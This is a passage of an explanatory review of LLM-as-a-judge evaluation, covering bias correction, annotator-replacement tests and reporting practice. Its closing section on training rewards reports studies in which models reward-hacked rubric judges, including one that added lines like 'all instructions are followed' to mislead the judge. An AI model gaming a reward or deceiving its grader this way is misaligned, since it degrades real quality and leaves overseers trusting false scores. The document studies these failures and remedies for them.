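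| Method | First model (60% suitable) | 95% interval | Second model (90% suitable), same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 65% | 63–67% | 87.5% |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | 53–67% | needs new labels |
| Correction by s and f | 60% | 53–66% | 90% |
| Subtracting the average error | 60% | 55–65% | 82.5% |

Lee and colleagues tested their corrected intervals in simulations with a judge whose s was 0.9 and f was 0.3. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the votes for calibration and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals contained the models' true win rates in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, which is often too wide to show which of two models is better.

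The judge's error rates may also differ between models. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on work people had produced with AI help. The correlation between the judge and the raters was 0.48 for work produced with Claude models and 0.18 for work produced with GPT models. The reported significance levels imply only about 27 pieces of work in each group, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, it would be risky to assume that the judge was equally accurate on both.

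Fiedler warns that even separate labels for each model can mislead if the labelled responses don't resemble the ones in the test, and that the recommended checks wouldn't detect this. If people labelled only explanations of science, for example, the resulting s and f might be wrong for explanations of divorce or death, where suitability depends more on what might upset a child.

### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a rater

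Sometimes an evaluator only needs evidence that a judge can replace a human rater, not a corrected score. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out one human rater at a time and comparing how well the judge and that rater match the others. The judge wins the comparison if the data show that it trails the rater by no more than a chosen margin, which allows for the judge's lower cost. A judge that wins against at least half of the raters passes the test.

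Suppose the teacher, the parent and the librarian grade the same explanations, and the parent and the librarian always agree. A judge that copies those two will pass, even though it contradicts the teacher every time the teacher disagrees with them. The test measures whether a judge agrees with a group of raters, so it protects a minority view no better than a majority vote does.

It also needs several people to label the same responses, which large projects often avoid. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this requirement. It tests whether agreement in a mixed panel of people and LLM judges is at most slightly lower than in an all-human panel, and it works even if different people labelled different responses. About 100 labelled items are often enough. The paper recommends reporting the human raters' agreement next to the result, because matching people who hardly agree with each other proves little.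 It also notes that the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people, such as a common preference for detail.

### What to report

A reader can't interpret a score from an LLM judge without knowing how the evaluator produced it. In Pan and colleagues' CFBench trial, changing only the judge changed the score by 25 points. Identifying the judge by a name such as "GPT-4o" isn't specific enough, because providers release several dated versions under one name.

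For the invented example above, a useful report might read like this:

> GPT-4.1 graded each item in a separate call, with reasoning, at temperature 1 (the version and full prompt are in the appendix). We took the majority verdict of three runs, and 6% of verdicts changed between runs. The raw pass rate on the audience item was 65%. Correcting it with a sample of 200 human-labelled responses lowered it to 60% (95% interval 53% to 66%). Three teachers labelled each response in the sample and were unanimous on 128.

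The last sentence matters most for a subjective constraint. Here the teachers disagreed on 72 of 200 explanations, or 36%, so a different panel could change the score by more than the interval suggests. If the evaluator publishes each rater's verdicts, other researchers can recalculate the score with a stricter rule, such as counting only unanimous passes.

*MEQA* asks benchmark builders to explain how they handle disagreement between raters, to check consistency with repeated or similar items, and to regularly compare LLM scores with expert scores. Some checks need no labels. DeShong and colleagues first look for scores that are missing, outside the scale, duplicated or all the same. In their test of dental hygiene coaches, their checks also revealed that some responses were cut off, which average scores would have hidden.

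### When grades become a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a judge's mistakes affect the model as well as its score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

> score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise largely cancels out over many training examples, but the bias doesn't. A model can therefore raise its reward by exploiting the bias without improving, which researchers call reward hacking.

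Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on hard constraints alone, on soft constraints alone, and on a mixture, with Qwen3 32B judging the soft ones. Training on soft constraints alone produced higher rewards but lower test scores than training on hard ones.

| Training | IFEval (hard constraints) | CFBench (both kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 44 |
| Hard constraints only | 80.8 | 49 |
| Soft constraints only | 77.8 | 47 |
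| Both | 78.4 | 51 |

The researchers conclude that the model exploited the judge's biases, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Soft constraints may simply be easier to satisfy, which would also raise the reward, and a model trained on hard constraints should do better on a test that contains only hard constraints. Training on soft constraints still improved both scores over the original model, and the mixture did best on CFBench, so the false passes seem to have reduced the benefit of the training without eliminating it.

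Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured false passes during training more directly. They trained the same Qwen model on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b). Every 25 steps, they took the rubric items that the training judge had newly passed and measured the share that three leading models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

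Part of the rise could happen without exploitation, because random errors make up a larger share of the new passes when real improvement slows down. But the model trained with the weak medical judge also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, between steps 200 and 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

The false passes fell into three groups of similar size: the judge passed a response that met only part of an item, credited something the response never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the nine-year-old example, an error of the first kind might be passing an answer for explaining its terms when it explains only one of them. Both judges made these errors in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other judge.

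Using a stronger judge therefore has the clearest effect, but it costs more, and developers choose weak judges partly because training needs so many verdicts. Researchers have also tried cheaper methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed 30% to 50% of the rubric items from the reward at each step. They reason that generic items such as "well-organized" recur in many rubrics, so a model can earn the reward under all of them with one trick, such as opening each answer with a bulleted summary. If an item sometimes disappears, the trick earns the reward less reliably.

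On science questions, a stronger judge's score for the largest model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%, while the training judge's score kept rising. Dropout, which removed half of the items at each step, slowed the decline, but the stronger judge's score still fell from a peak of 69.8% to about 53%. On medical questions, dropout recovered only about 2 points. Stopping training at the peak would have preserved more of the score than dropout did, but the training judge's scores don't show when the peak has been reached.

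Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference in likelihood with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models rated the responses highest.

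Other remedies target the judge or the rubric. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark and training method from Meta, the model learned to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. The researchers added two rubric items that check for such tricks and report that this solved the problem, though the items would not stop a trick that nobody had noticed. They also trained the judge on human verdicts, and its agreement with people reached an F1 score of 0.728. Surge AI (2025), which helped to build the benchmark, says that this is 41% better than ordinary prompting and that Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF after training. AdvancedIF uses the same kind of rubric as the training.

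Zeng and colleagues replaced the large judge with three very small ones, for style, structure and meaning, and trained each on Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 61.5 on five benchmarks after training with these judges, compared with 57.3 after training with Qwen3 32B as the judge. Training with the small judges took about a third of the time. Their precision was up to 12 points higher than Qwen3 32B's, but it was measured against Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts, so any bias they had learned from that model would count as accuracy. Three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, so they are a poor test of whether Qwen2.5 7B got better at tone.

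Even an accurate judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues gave a model medical training using the stronger judge, then had the three leading models compare its responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for rewarding responses that included something, and less than 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted content.

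A rubric for nine-year-olds could easily have the same flaw. If it rewards definitions, examples and reassurance, a model can raise its score by adding more of all three, even when the answer becomes too long for a child to finish. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing such defects before training starts, which would help with faults that someone can foresee. One obvious repair is to add an item that penalises unnecessary detail, but the teacher and the parent would disagree about which details in answer B are unnecessary.
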